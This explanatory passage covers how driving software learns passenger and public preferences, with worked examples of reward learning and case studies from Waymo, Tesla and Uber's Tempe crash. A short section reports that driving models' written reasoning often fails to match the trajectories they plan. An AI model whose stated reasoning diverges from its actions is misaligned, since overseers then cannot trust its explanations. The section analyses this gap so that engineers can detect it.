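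People make mistakes, so the algorithm also needs a model of how they choose. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use a standard one:

P(trajectory) = exp(β × score) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × score) over all possible trajectories)

A trajectory is a path together with its timing. The parameter β measures how reliably people pick the trajectory that scores best. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost never choose a worse option.

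Bobu and colleagues tested a neural-network form of inverse reinforcement learning on a robot arm carrying a coffee cup. In one task, the arm had to keep away from a laptop while accounting for its distance from the table. From ten expert demonstrations, the network learned roughly where the laptop was, but not how to trade off the two goals. More demonstrations did not steadily reduce its errors.

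Ranking the demonstrations gives an algorithm more information. Bayesian T-REX, a ranked form of inverse reinforcement learning, favours weights that give the better-ranked trip of each pair the higher score. It returns a probability for each set of weights instead of a single answer. In the example of the three trips across town, a passenger who only picks C narrows the penalty per hard braking to between 7 and 20 seconds. A passenger who ranks C first, B second and A last narrows it to between 10 and 20 seconds, provided the ranking contains no mistakes.

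Demonstrations have a further problem in cars, because many people want to be driven more cautiously than they drive themselves. The students in Basu and colleagues' simulator study had this preference. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) gives this mismatch as a reason to ask people to compare rides instead of demonstrating how to drive.

### One choice between two rides

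Suppose the software considers only two penalties for each hard braking, 0.1 and 0.3 minutes, and treats them as equally likely. A passenger then chooses trip B (22 minutes, no hard brakings) over trip A (20 minutes, 12 hard brakings).

With a penalty of 0.1, A costs 21.2 minutes and B costs 22, so B is worse by 0.8. If β is 1 per minute, the chance of choosing B anyway is 1/(1 + e^0.8), or 31%. With a penalty of 0.3, B is better by 1.6 minutes and the chance of choosing it is 1/(1 + e^−1.6), or 83%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the higher penalty after the choice:

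(0.5 × 0.83) ÷ (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.31) = 0.73

A second, independent choice of B would raise it to 88%. How much the system can learn from one choice depends heavily on β, which engineers usually have to assume.

| β (per minute) | Probability of the 0.3 penalty after one choice of B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 98% |

An engineer who overrates passengers' consistency will therefore be nearly certain after a single tap on a screen.

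The software can also choose which question to ask. The best question is one that a passenger would answer differently depending on which of the two candidate penalties matches their preferences. With β = 1, the three possible questions compare as follows.

| Answer | Chance if the penalty is 0.1 | Chance if the penalty is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| B rather than A | 31% | 83% |
| C rather than A | 48% | 85% |
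| B rather than C | 33% | 48% |

A and B are the most useful pair to compare. Comparing B with C would waste the passenger's time, because the passenger would be almost equally likely to choose either under the higher penalty, and the odds would be similar under the lower one.

Finding the best question takes a lot of computation when there are many attributes. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) therefore proposes generating several questions at once, although people may then have to answer more of them. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) instead prepared 7,000 questions about driving in advance, from 40 traffic situations and 19 plausible reward functions. Each question showed two simulated drives, each the best possible under some reward function, so people were in effect comparing objectives.

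The reward functions in that study had seven attributes, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane, but none measured braking or jerk. A person who disliked hard braking could have answered all 7,000 questions without the reward function gaining a weight for it. Their answers would instead have shifted the weights on whichever listed attributes correlated with gentle braking.

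### Treating the written objective as evidence

An engineer who writes down a reward function also gives evidence of what they want, even if the function is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, interpret the written weights in the light of the world the engineer had in mind when choosing them:

P(w | written weights) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) ÷ Z(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true weights, and P(w) is how likely it seemed beforehand. The list φ records how much of each attribute the robot produces when it optimises the written weights in the training world, so w·φ is that behaviour's score under the candidate weights. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every objective the engineer could have written. Dividing by it prevents a candidate from seeming likely merely because it scores everything highly. This time, β measures how good the engineer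 is at writing objectives.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where a robot had to reach a target. In their scenario, the engineer wrote an objective that rewarded reaching the target and favored dirt over grass, but forgot that lava might exist. The training map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test map. The robot can't touch lava on a map without any, whatever its objective, so the lava weight changes neither w·φ nor Z(w), and every possible lava weight stays as likely as it was before training.

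The robot then samples candidate weights and plans for the worst of them. If the sample contains lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, it plans as if entering lava loses 10 points, so it goes round. Robots that planned directly from the written weights ran into lava more often. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It worked much worse when software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. In that case the robot had to work out which weights on the raw numbers would match behaviour planned from those labels, as well as how uncertain the weights were.

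Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The plan also depends on a reference point, since a robot can only judge a risk by comparing it with something. If the reference is its starting point, a very uncertain robot stays there. A car that did this would stop in the street whenever it met something new and hold up the drivers behind it, as in the plastic bag case.

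The method has a more basic weakness for passenger comfort, because it protects only against things that were absent when the engineer chose the weights. If the simulated car braked hard throughout training and the engineer still gave braking a weight of zero, the formula treats the zero as evidence that the engineer didn't mind hard braking, when the engineer may simply not have felt it.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting engineers write a separate reward function for each environment. The software treats each function as its own piece of evidence and combines them. An engineer could then tune a car for clear weather without also having to account for rain.

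### Pushing the robot

When a person pushes a robot arm, conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance and return the arm to its original path once the person lets go, so the person has to push again next time. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. They report that robots that learned from pushes did their tasks better and left users more satisfied.

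One version of the algorithm, which Bobu and colleagues also use, first works out the whole path that the push implies. It then compares the two paths and adjusts the penalties:

new penalties = old penalties − α × (attribute totals on the corrected path − totals on the original path)

The number α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose an arm carries a cup high above a table and someone pushes it down. The total for height falls from 50 to 30. The arm also swings slightly towards the person, so the total for closeness to people rises from 10 to 12. With α = 0.01, the penalty for height rises by 0.2, as the person intended, but the penalty for closeness falls by 0.02, although the person did not mean to bring the arm nearer.

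A simple remedy is to adjust only the penalty for the attribute that changed most. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which this reduced unintended learning. This rule would adjust the wrong penalty if someone pushed the arm to make a small but important change, such as moving it two centimetres further from a child's face, and another attribute changed more.

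### When nothing on the list explains the correction

Suppose a passenger chooses trip D over trip B. Trip D lasts 24 minutes, has 12 hard brakings and runs along the seafront. It is worse than B on both time and braking, so it scores lower under any sensible penalty. With β = 1, the probability of choosing D is 4% if the penalty is 0.1 minutes per hard braking and 0.4% if it is 0.3. A passenger who ignored time and braking and chose at random would pick D 50% of the time.

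Software that started with equal probabilities for β = 0 and β = 1 would now put the probability of β = 0 at about 96%. Bobu and colleagues use this method to detect missing attributes. Their robot estimates β after each correction. A low value means the listed attributes can't explain what the person did, so the robot asks for help before changing any penalties.

A low β can also mean that the passenger tapped the wrong button. Repeating the choice helps tell the two apart, since someone choosing at random would pick D five times in a row only 3% of the time. But the test fails if the missing attribute tends to occur with a listed one. Suppose trip A also has many abrupt lane changes, and the passenger chooses B to avoid those. Hard braking also explains the choice, so β stays high and the software wrongly raises the penalty for hard braking.

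When Bobu and colleagues' robot detects a gap, it prompts a person for demonstrations called feature traces. To teach it to avoid the laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels right, then repeats this in other directions. The new attribute, closeness to the laptop, should decrease from each point to the next. A trace of 39 points, the average in their experiment, yields 741 comparisons between pairs of points. Ten such traces yield about 7,400, enough to train a small neural network. The robot adds the learned attribute to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to set the weight.

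In all three tasks, this method gave a more accurate reward function than inverse reinforcement learning did with more data. Twelve people new to the method also taught attributes in a simulator, and did much better than chance. However, they all had a technical background, and the researchers told them which attribute to teach, whereas a passenger would have to work out what was bothering them. Bobu and colleagues say that people may know about an attribute such as comfort without knowing how to teach it.

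*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn attributes one at a time before deployment. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, people can correct the robot by moving the laptop instead of the arm. Because the robot's path stays the same, the object that moved must be the reason for the correction. Passengers could edit a simulated street in the same way, since they can't move a real junction or a row of parked cars.

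Other researchers try to find missing attributes without special lessons. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) had a neural network learn one new driving attribute from people's choices between drives. Adding it to an existing list of attributes improved predictions of those choices. The result differed from person to person. Engineers still have to work out what the learned attribute means before they can judge whether it should affect a real car.

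*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) found that a combined method performed better than feature traces when one or more attributes were missing, but the "people" in that comparison were programs that already had the correct reward function. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that identifies attributes the demonstrations leave unclear and requests more demonstrations aimed at them. This method suits an attribute that is on the list but has an uncertain weight.

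### Human ratings of driving

Recent driving models often plan a trajectory directly from camera images, so engineers have no short list of weights to adjust. They can still train the model on people's judgements of its plans. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as construction zones and animals on the road, from the driverless-car company Waymo. For each situation, trained raters select three possible five-second drives and score them from 0 to 10.

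Each drive starts with 10 points. Raters subtract 2 for a problem with safety, traffic law or reaction time. They subtract 1 for unnecessary or sudden braking, or for inefficient driving, and can subtract more if several faults coincide. These deductions are also weights that somebody at Waymo had to choose. The raters judge from recordings and plotted paths, so they don't feel the braking they are scoring.

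A model's plan gets the score of the rated drive it is close to after 3 and 5 seconds. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, it must be within 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at 3 seconds. At 5 seconds, the limits are 7.2 metres lengthwise and 1.8 metres sideways. Beyond those limits, the score drops quickly, to a minimum of 4.

This allows a lot of uncomfortable driving. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, and the top-rated drive slows it at 2 metres per second squared for all 5 seconds. It covers 33 metres in the first 3 seconds and 45 metres in 5. Another plan holds its speed for 1.5 seconds, brakes at 6 metres per second squared for the next 1.5 seconds, and then continues at 5 metres per second. It covers 35.25 metres in the first 3 seconds and 45.25 metres in 5, so it gets the same score, even though it brakes three times as hard and a rater might have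 preferred the gentler drive.

The ratings capture something that imitation misses. Across 19 entries in Waymo's public competition, models whose plans were closer to the recorded drive tended to get better ratings, but the correlation was weak. *Poutine* (2025) used the rater score as the reward in a final round of reinforcement learning, which raised its driving model's score from 7.91 to 7.99. Xu and colleagues attribute the model's success partly to training on the same measure the competition used. A gain of 0.08 on that measure doesn't show that passengers would notice any improvement.

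Some preference training uses no new human judgements. Preference tuning makes a trained model more likely to produce outputs labelled good and less likely to produce those labelled bad. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines preference tuning with computed scores for every candidate drive, because preference tuning alone can be unstable. *FocusDrive* (2026) has its model generate several plans for the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score covers collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. If all the plans in a group differ only in something the score omits, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the difference.

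### Learning from takeovers

When a driver takes over from an automated car, the car records what it was doing, when the driver intervened and what the driver did instead. *TakeAD* (2025) turns takeover records into comparisons that rank the takeover action above the model's own choice. Its takeovers happened in simulation and came from an automated expert that had information the driving model lacked, so they don't show when ordinary drivers would step in.

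Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan is reasonable, and sometimes take over late, after the car should already have started to slow down or turn. A model that copies recordings of late takeovers would learn to react late too.

Their method creates alternatives for the last six seconds before each takeover. It moves the driver's correction earlier in half-second steps, and adds the car's own unused plans and random variations of those plans. At 14 metres per second, starting the correction two seconds earlier gives the car 28 more metres. A neural network then scores the alternatives. The researchers train it to give lower scores to whatever the car did just before a takeover, without specifying which alternative would have been right.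 If the best alternative beats the recorded drive by a set margin, it replaces that drive as the driving model's training example.

Ren and colleagues tested the updated model in simulated scenes reconstructed from real roads. Its success rate rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, while a model that copied the drivers' corrections directly reached 75.3%. So more than half of the improvement came from treating the takeovers as imperfect evidence. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) likewise collects training data around takeovers and builds separate examples for the moments before them.

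Takeovers mostly reveal faults that drivers won't tolerate. In Ren and colleagues' recordings, 36% of takeovers concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacles, which leaves 8% for braking, traffic signals and everything else. Many drivers probably put up with a jerky stop because taking over won't help once they have felt it. Passengers in a driverless car may have no way to take over, so the only evidence of their preferences is what they say or do after the ride.

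### Driving styles set in words

A passenger could also tell the car how to drive. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model to respond to remarks such as "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work". A large language model such as GPT-5 translates each remark and a description of the traffic into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort. It also sets a preferred speed, limits on steering and acceleration, and the shortest time to a possible collision that still counts as safe. These numbers define the reward during training.

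This spares passengers from having to work out how many extra minutes of travel they would accept to avoid one hard braking. But the comfort reward depends only on whether the car stays within the limits, so a harsh manoeuvre just below the limit earns as much as a gentle one. Requests that don't fit the three attributes, such as avoiding cobblestones, have no term of their own. The instructions can also change the safety threshold, so one person's hurry may reduce the safety margin for everyone nearby, who had no say in it.

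The model also learns each user's long-term style. Thirty people drove 20 scenarios in a simulator, and the researchers rewarded the model for acting like the person whose profile it received. Wang and colleagues report that people could recognise the resulting styles as the drivers' own. This is weak evidence that the drivers would prefer those styles, because the students in Basu and colleagues' study usually wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did. The researchers could have tested preference more directly by having the same thirty people ride as passengers, without telling them whose style the car was using, and letting them ask for changes.

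### Do large models already know?

Large language models learn from text in which people constantly describe what they like and dislike. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this makes human values easier to specify than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested. They had used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, to illustrate how an objective leaves out things its author cares about. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally did what he meant instead of what he literally said, and that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person, in answers anyone could read. Engineers might soon be able to use such answers as an adequate measure of human values.

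Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the right preferences into the machine, and that this is harder because human values are complex, so there is more to get right. Another critic said that a program could also phone a random person and ask what was good, and that this wouldn't solve much. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone lacks context and is too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the machine.

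Much of this dispute is about machines far more powerful than a car. For driving, Barnett's argument seems strongest when applied to the list of attributes. People have written a lot about carsickness and taxi drivers who brake too hard, so a language model asked to review a reward function has a good chance of noticing that comfort is missing. Models have also improved considerably since GPT-4, and engineers could run such a review cheaply before each release.

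The argument is weaker for weights, meaning how much people would give up of one thing to get another. Text may show that people dislike hard braking, but it probably contains few reliable statements of how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid it. Passengers' answers depend on how they are asked, and people form some criteria only while judging results. A language model can predict the average answer to a survey question, but it can't be relied on to predict what a passenger will think after a month of rides when even the passenger doesn't know.

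Engineers have often left preferences out of objectives despite knowing about them. They have long known that passengers want a comfortable ride, yet Abouelazm and colleagues found nine papers whose reward functions left comfort out. Information about preferences in a language model likewise helps only if it affects the objective or the driving.

### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a test that includes a comparison of the two. The test uses rare situations filmed in and around several German cities and the Black Forest, with reasoning written by experts. The models' driving did not reliably match their written reasoning.

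*More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) also reports a disconnect between reasoning and planning in driving models. Its training set-up shows how one could arise. The model earned separate rewards for planning positions close to the recorded drive, matching speeds and answering in the right format. None depended on whether the plan followed from the explanation. The model could write that it should slow down gently for a pedestrian, plan a hard stop, and still earn the full reward if the human driver in the recording had braked hard.

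Engineers could check whether the same gap exists for passenger comfort by asking a model how a passenger would want it to stop, then measuring the deceleration in the trajectory it plans. If the answer is "gently" but the planned deceleration is 6 metres per second squared with plenty of road left, teaching the model more about passengers is unlikely to help. The engineers would instead need to reward gentle braking in the trajectories it plans.

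## What riders, neighbours and other road users found missing in deployed cars

The comfort experiments covered only passengers, none of whom had to be anywhere on time. Cars in daily service carry people who are late for work, and they also affect pedestrians, fire crews and neighbours trying to sleep. Most of the evidence about these people's objections comes from news reports, company statements, recall filings and one accident investigation. These sources can show that someone objected to something, but not how many others agreed.

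### From timid to assertive

For years, Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco were among the most cautious cars on the road. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes them waiting at stop signs while other drivers went first. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, avoided them for trips downtown. One had kept her waiting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

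Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that cars that drive too passively disrupt traffic. He said that making the cars "confidently assertive" was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. So Waymo had its own reasons for the change, and it is unclear how much riders' complaints contributed.

Waymo changed the driving style through software updates. By June 2025, SFist (2025) was reporting that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, and to cross double yellow lines to get round stopped delivery trucks. Ludwick pointed out that the rules conflict, because a driver shouldn't cross the line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either. Waymo has settled the conflict as a human driver would, by crossing the line. nuTonomy's engineers had to settle the same question for their blocked lane.

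Jeffries now takes Waymos downtown and thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass closer to other cars than she expects. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, was crossing in front of a Waymo and was surprised when it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. If he still had 7 metres to walk at 1.4 metres per second, the car would have saved its rider and the drivers behind 5 seconds by not waiting for him to reach the kerb.

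In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a fine because nobody was driving, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025). Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents, so the car may simply have missed the sign. A car that passes stopped vehicles must also recognise the ones it may not pass, such as school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) covers a failure to do this, though it may have had nothing to do with the more aggressive driving style.

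Serious crashes don't seem to have become more common. At the time of Bindley's article, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, it put the reduction at 95%, over 270 million miles. If both figures are cumulative and use the same benchmark, Waymo must have done better in the later miles than in the earlier ones. But this is the company's own analysis, the mix of roads has changed, and crash counts don't include incidents where a car only startles a pedestrian.

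Cossette Drossler, one of only a handful of people Bindley quotes, doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust it to judge when rolling through is safe. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. A single weight on caution can't capture her preference, because it depends on how good the car's judgement is.

### A wish the law rules out

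FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* describes a ride by Harry Campbell, founder of The Driverless Digest and one of the first people to take a Waymo on a Los Angeles freeway. The car kept mostly to the right-hand lanes and never exceeded the 65 mph limit. Campbell gave the trip a B-plus and wished the car could go faster than the limit.

On a 20-mile trip, driving at 75 mph instead of 65 would save him about two and a half minutes. It would also give the car a third more kinetic energy, which makes any crash worse for the people in other vehicles too.

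Waymo kept to the speed limit, though it said this could change as the technology develops. It had already allowed itself a small margin. *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) quotes a company spokeswoman saying the cars will stay at or below 65 mph but "sometimes it might go to say, 68." One reason for some flexibility is that drivers doing 75 have to change lanes to pass a car doing 65.

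Software that learned Campbell's preferences from his choices would correctly conclude that he likes speed. It would not learn to keep to 65, so engineers have to impose the limit separately, for instance as a higher-ranked rule.

### Honking in the car park

In late July 2024, Waymo began parking idle cars in a San Francisco lot next to several apartment buildings. Whenever one reversed into a space, parked Waymos nearby honked at it, often in the middle of the night. Waymo said it had recently added a feature that honks when another car reverses too close, to prevent low-speed collisions (IoT World Today, *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking*, 2024). The company said the feature worked well in the city, but it "didn't quite anticipate" how often the cars would honk in its own lots.

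A car on a street rarely meets another one reversing towards it. In a parking lot, if 50 cars came in twice a night and two parked cars honked at each of them every time, the neighbours would hear 200 honks. The honking feature worked as intended, but its designers had apparently not considered that it could disturb people's sleep.

Randol White, who lived next door, had asked Waymo to stop the honking and heard nothing. "You're just yelling into the void," he says in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). White had used the service several times and, as a cyclist, found the cars much safer to share a road with than human drivers, so a survey of riders might well have counted him as a satisfied customer.

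Waymo gave more details after a local television report, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024). Its first fix failed, and NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports at least two updates since the honking began. Another neighbour, Sophia Tung, set up a livestream of the lot. She then interviewed Waymo's director of product and operations, Vishay Nihalani, on the stream, according to Mogg's *Waymo’s honking robocars finally fall silent*. He agreed that one driverless car has no good reason to honk at another in a car park, and said that a new patch should stop the honking.

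This correction probably did little harm, because the cars can still honk at people on the road. It would do more harm if the software also stopped the cars from warning someone walking through the lot.

### The power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, holding up everyone behind them. The videos made the problem public immediately.

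Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog of requests formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 150 a minute, 500 are waiting after ten minutes, and a car that sends a request then waits five minutes for an answer. A test with one car at one traffic light without power would not have revealed this delay.

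Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

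Waymo paused the service and brought its cars back to their depots in waves. It then began giving them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment. If the cars now request fewer checks, people will review fewer of their decisions at junctions where the lights have failed and other drivers may be confused. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also knock out the phone network, and then extra remote staff wouldn't help.

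Baron writes that San Francisco's emergency officials and local politicians had already grown frustrated and angry as robotaxis repeatedly blocked first responders' vehicles. By December 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders, in several countries, to deal with its cars. The training should help a fire crew get past a stopped car, but the crew has to spend time on a problem the company created.

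Stopping when unsure usually protects the people in the car. But if an ambulance is stuck behind the car, the delay may be more dangerous for its patient than a careful crossing would have been. An objective that covers only collisions and the rider's trip doesn't account for that patient.

### Rolling stops by choice

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, let owners choose a driving profile called Chill, Average or Assertive. From October 2021, the software could roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, it could do this only if, among other conditions, the owner had enabled the function, the car was travelling below 5.6 mph, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The Drive reports that both the Average and Assertive profiles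 allowed rolling stops, while Motor Authority mentions only Assertive.

Rolling through instead of stopping saves little time. The function's speed limit is 2.5 metres per second. A car that brakes from that speed to a halt and then accelerates back to it, both at 2 metres per second squared, takes 2.5 seconds to cover about 3 metres. A car that keeps rolling covers the same distance in 1.25 seconds, so it saves 1.25 seconds plus any time it would have stood still.

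The rolling-stop function gave owners what they had asked for. It put at risk people the car's sensors might miss, who had not chosen the profile. Tesla had openly promoted the feature, as CarExpert notes, so nobody had to discover it. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, the company agreed to a software recall, which NHTSA said covered up to 53,822 cars. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla told owners to expect the update from early February. The change added a second or two to their journey at each empty junction.

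Tesla knew of no collisions related to rolling stops, but that is weak evidence that they were safe. Suppose each of the 53,822 cars had made one rolling stop a day for the roughly 100 days before the recall, for a total of about 5.4 million. By a standard rule of thumb, having no collisions in that many stops is still compatible with a true rate as high as one in 1.8 million. At that rate, a million cars each making one rolling stop a day would cause about 200 collisions a year.

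A driver who rolls through a stop sign has looked at that particular junction and can be fined for getting it wrong. A profile applies the same software at every junction, and a pedestrian can't see which setting the car is using. These differences weaken the argument that a profile only preserves a choice drivers have always made, since they set risks for other people when they choose how fast to drive and how much space to leave.

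NHTSA's notice covered only the rolling stops, which are illegal. According to CarExpert, the Assertive profile also followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often. Limiting settings according to who bears the risk would make more sense than banning every setting that adds any, since almost any faster trip adds some. Owners could choose the route and how gently the car pulls away, while a public standard set the minimum gap to other cars and the minimum care towards pedestrians. Owners could ask for more caution than the standard required, but not less.

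Incomplete stops continued after the recall. Fortune (2023) reports a further recall of 362,758 Teslas in February 2023. NHTSA's notice again gave incomplete stops as one example, and the software also didn't always follow speed limits.

### How a car came to hold back its brakes

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did.

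The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It stopped using her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians trying to cross away from a crosswalk. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

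The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression", and used it whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the human operator time to take over, but no alert sounded during it. Afterwards, the car would brake up to those limits only if this could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

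The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed emergency braking because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The preliminary report, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018), gives the purpose as "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." Engineers were also under pressure to make the ride comfortable. According to Business Insider, a product team asked them in November 2017 to consider "rider-experience metrics", and allowed one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency actions.

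In their email, they gave safety as the reason, since sudden braking or swerving could be dangerous if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort cite employees and documents that attribute the decision partly to a wish to impress Uber's new chief executive on a test ride. The timing makes a link with comfort plausible but doesn't prove one.

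The target of one bad experience was ambitious. CityLab (2018) cites internal figures for one week in March 2017, when the cars averaged 2 miles between bad experiences. At that rate, a car would have had five or six on the 11.2-mile loop where Herzberg died. The software may have improved by November, and a law professor quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* warned against drawing conclusions from a single week. Engineers could approach the target either by improving the car's perception, which takes a long time, or by making the car react to fewer things.

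Making the car less sensitive also reduces protection, because the car can't distinguish false alarms from real ones. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 emergency alarms are false. Waiting one second before braking might spare passengers 999 jolts, but at 45 mph the car would travel another 20 metres before braking for the one real hazard. Riders would notice the smoother trips straight away, but the delay would go unnoticed until somebody stepped into the road.

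Limiting jerk has a similar effect. At 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognised the emergency. The car was then about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had braked immediately within its limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 31 to 35 mph, depending on how much it was already slowing for a planned turn. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted afterwards, the speed would have been about 22 or 23 mph. (These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.)

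Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving the car. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

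The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The braking limits set for comfort mattered because the software had failed to recognise Herzberg and the operator wasn't looking, so the limits alone didn't cause the death.

Uber removed the action suppression, let the car brake hard even when it could only soften an impact, and kept Volvo's system on. It also changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions and to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop, with two operators in each car. That result doesn't show how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at its former maximum of 45 mph.

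In 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Brad Templeton suggests making the decision to brake hard depend on the traffic behind. If nobody is close behind, the car can brake for a doubtful obstacle, though this will jolt the riders. If somebody is following closely, the car should brake hard only when the obstacle is more certain. This would keep more of the protection braking provides than a one-second wait in every emergency would.

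### Which fault was to blame

A complaint can come from a missing attribute, a wrong weight, poor perception or planning, or a preference formed only after the ride. The table sorts the cases by these four causes, though outsiders can only guess at what the companies' software contains.

| Case | Most likely fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timid Waymos | Wrong weight | The cars made progress, but gave way too readily |
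| Honking | Missing attribute | The feature took no account of neighbours' sleep |
| Power cut | Planning, mainly by the company | The cars had a rule for dark signals, but confirmation took too long |
| Tempe | Perception | The software never recognised a pedestrian, and the braking limits made this worse |
| Rolling stops | None of the four | The owner's preference conflicted with other people's safety |
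| Freeway speed | None of the four | The rider's preference conflicted with the law |

The first row is the least certain. A car may wait at a crosswalk because it can't predict whether somebody will step out. If so, better prediction would make it more assertive without any change to the weights in its objective. Only Waymo could find out, by running the old objective with the new prediction software.

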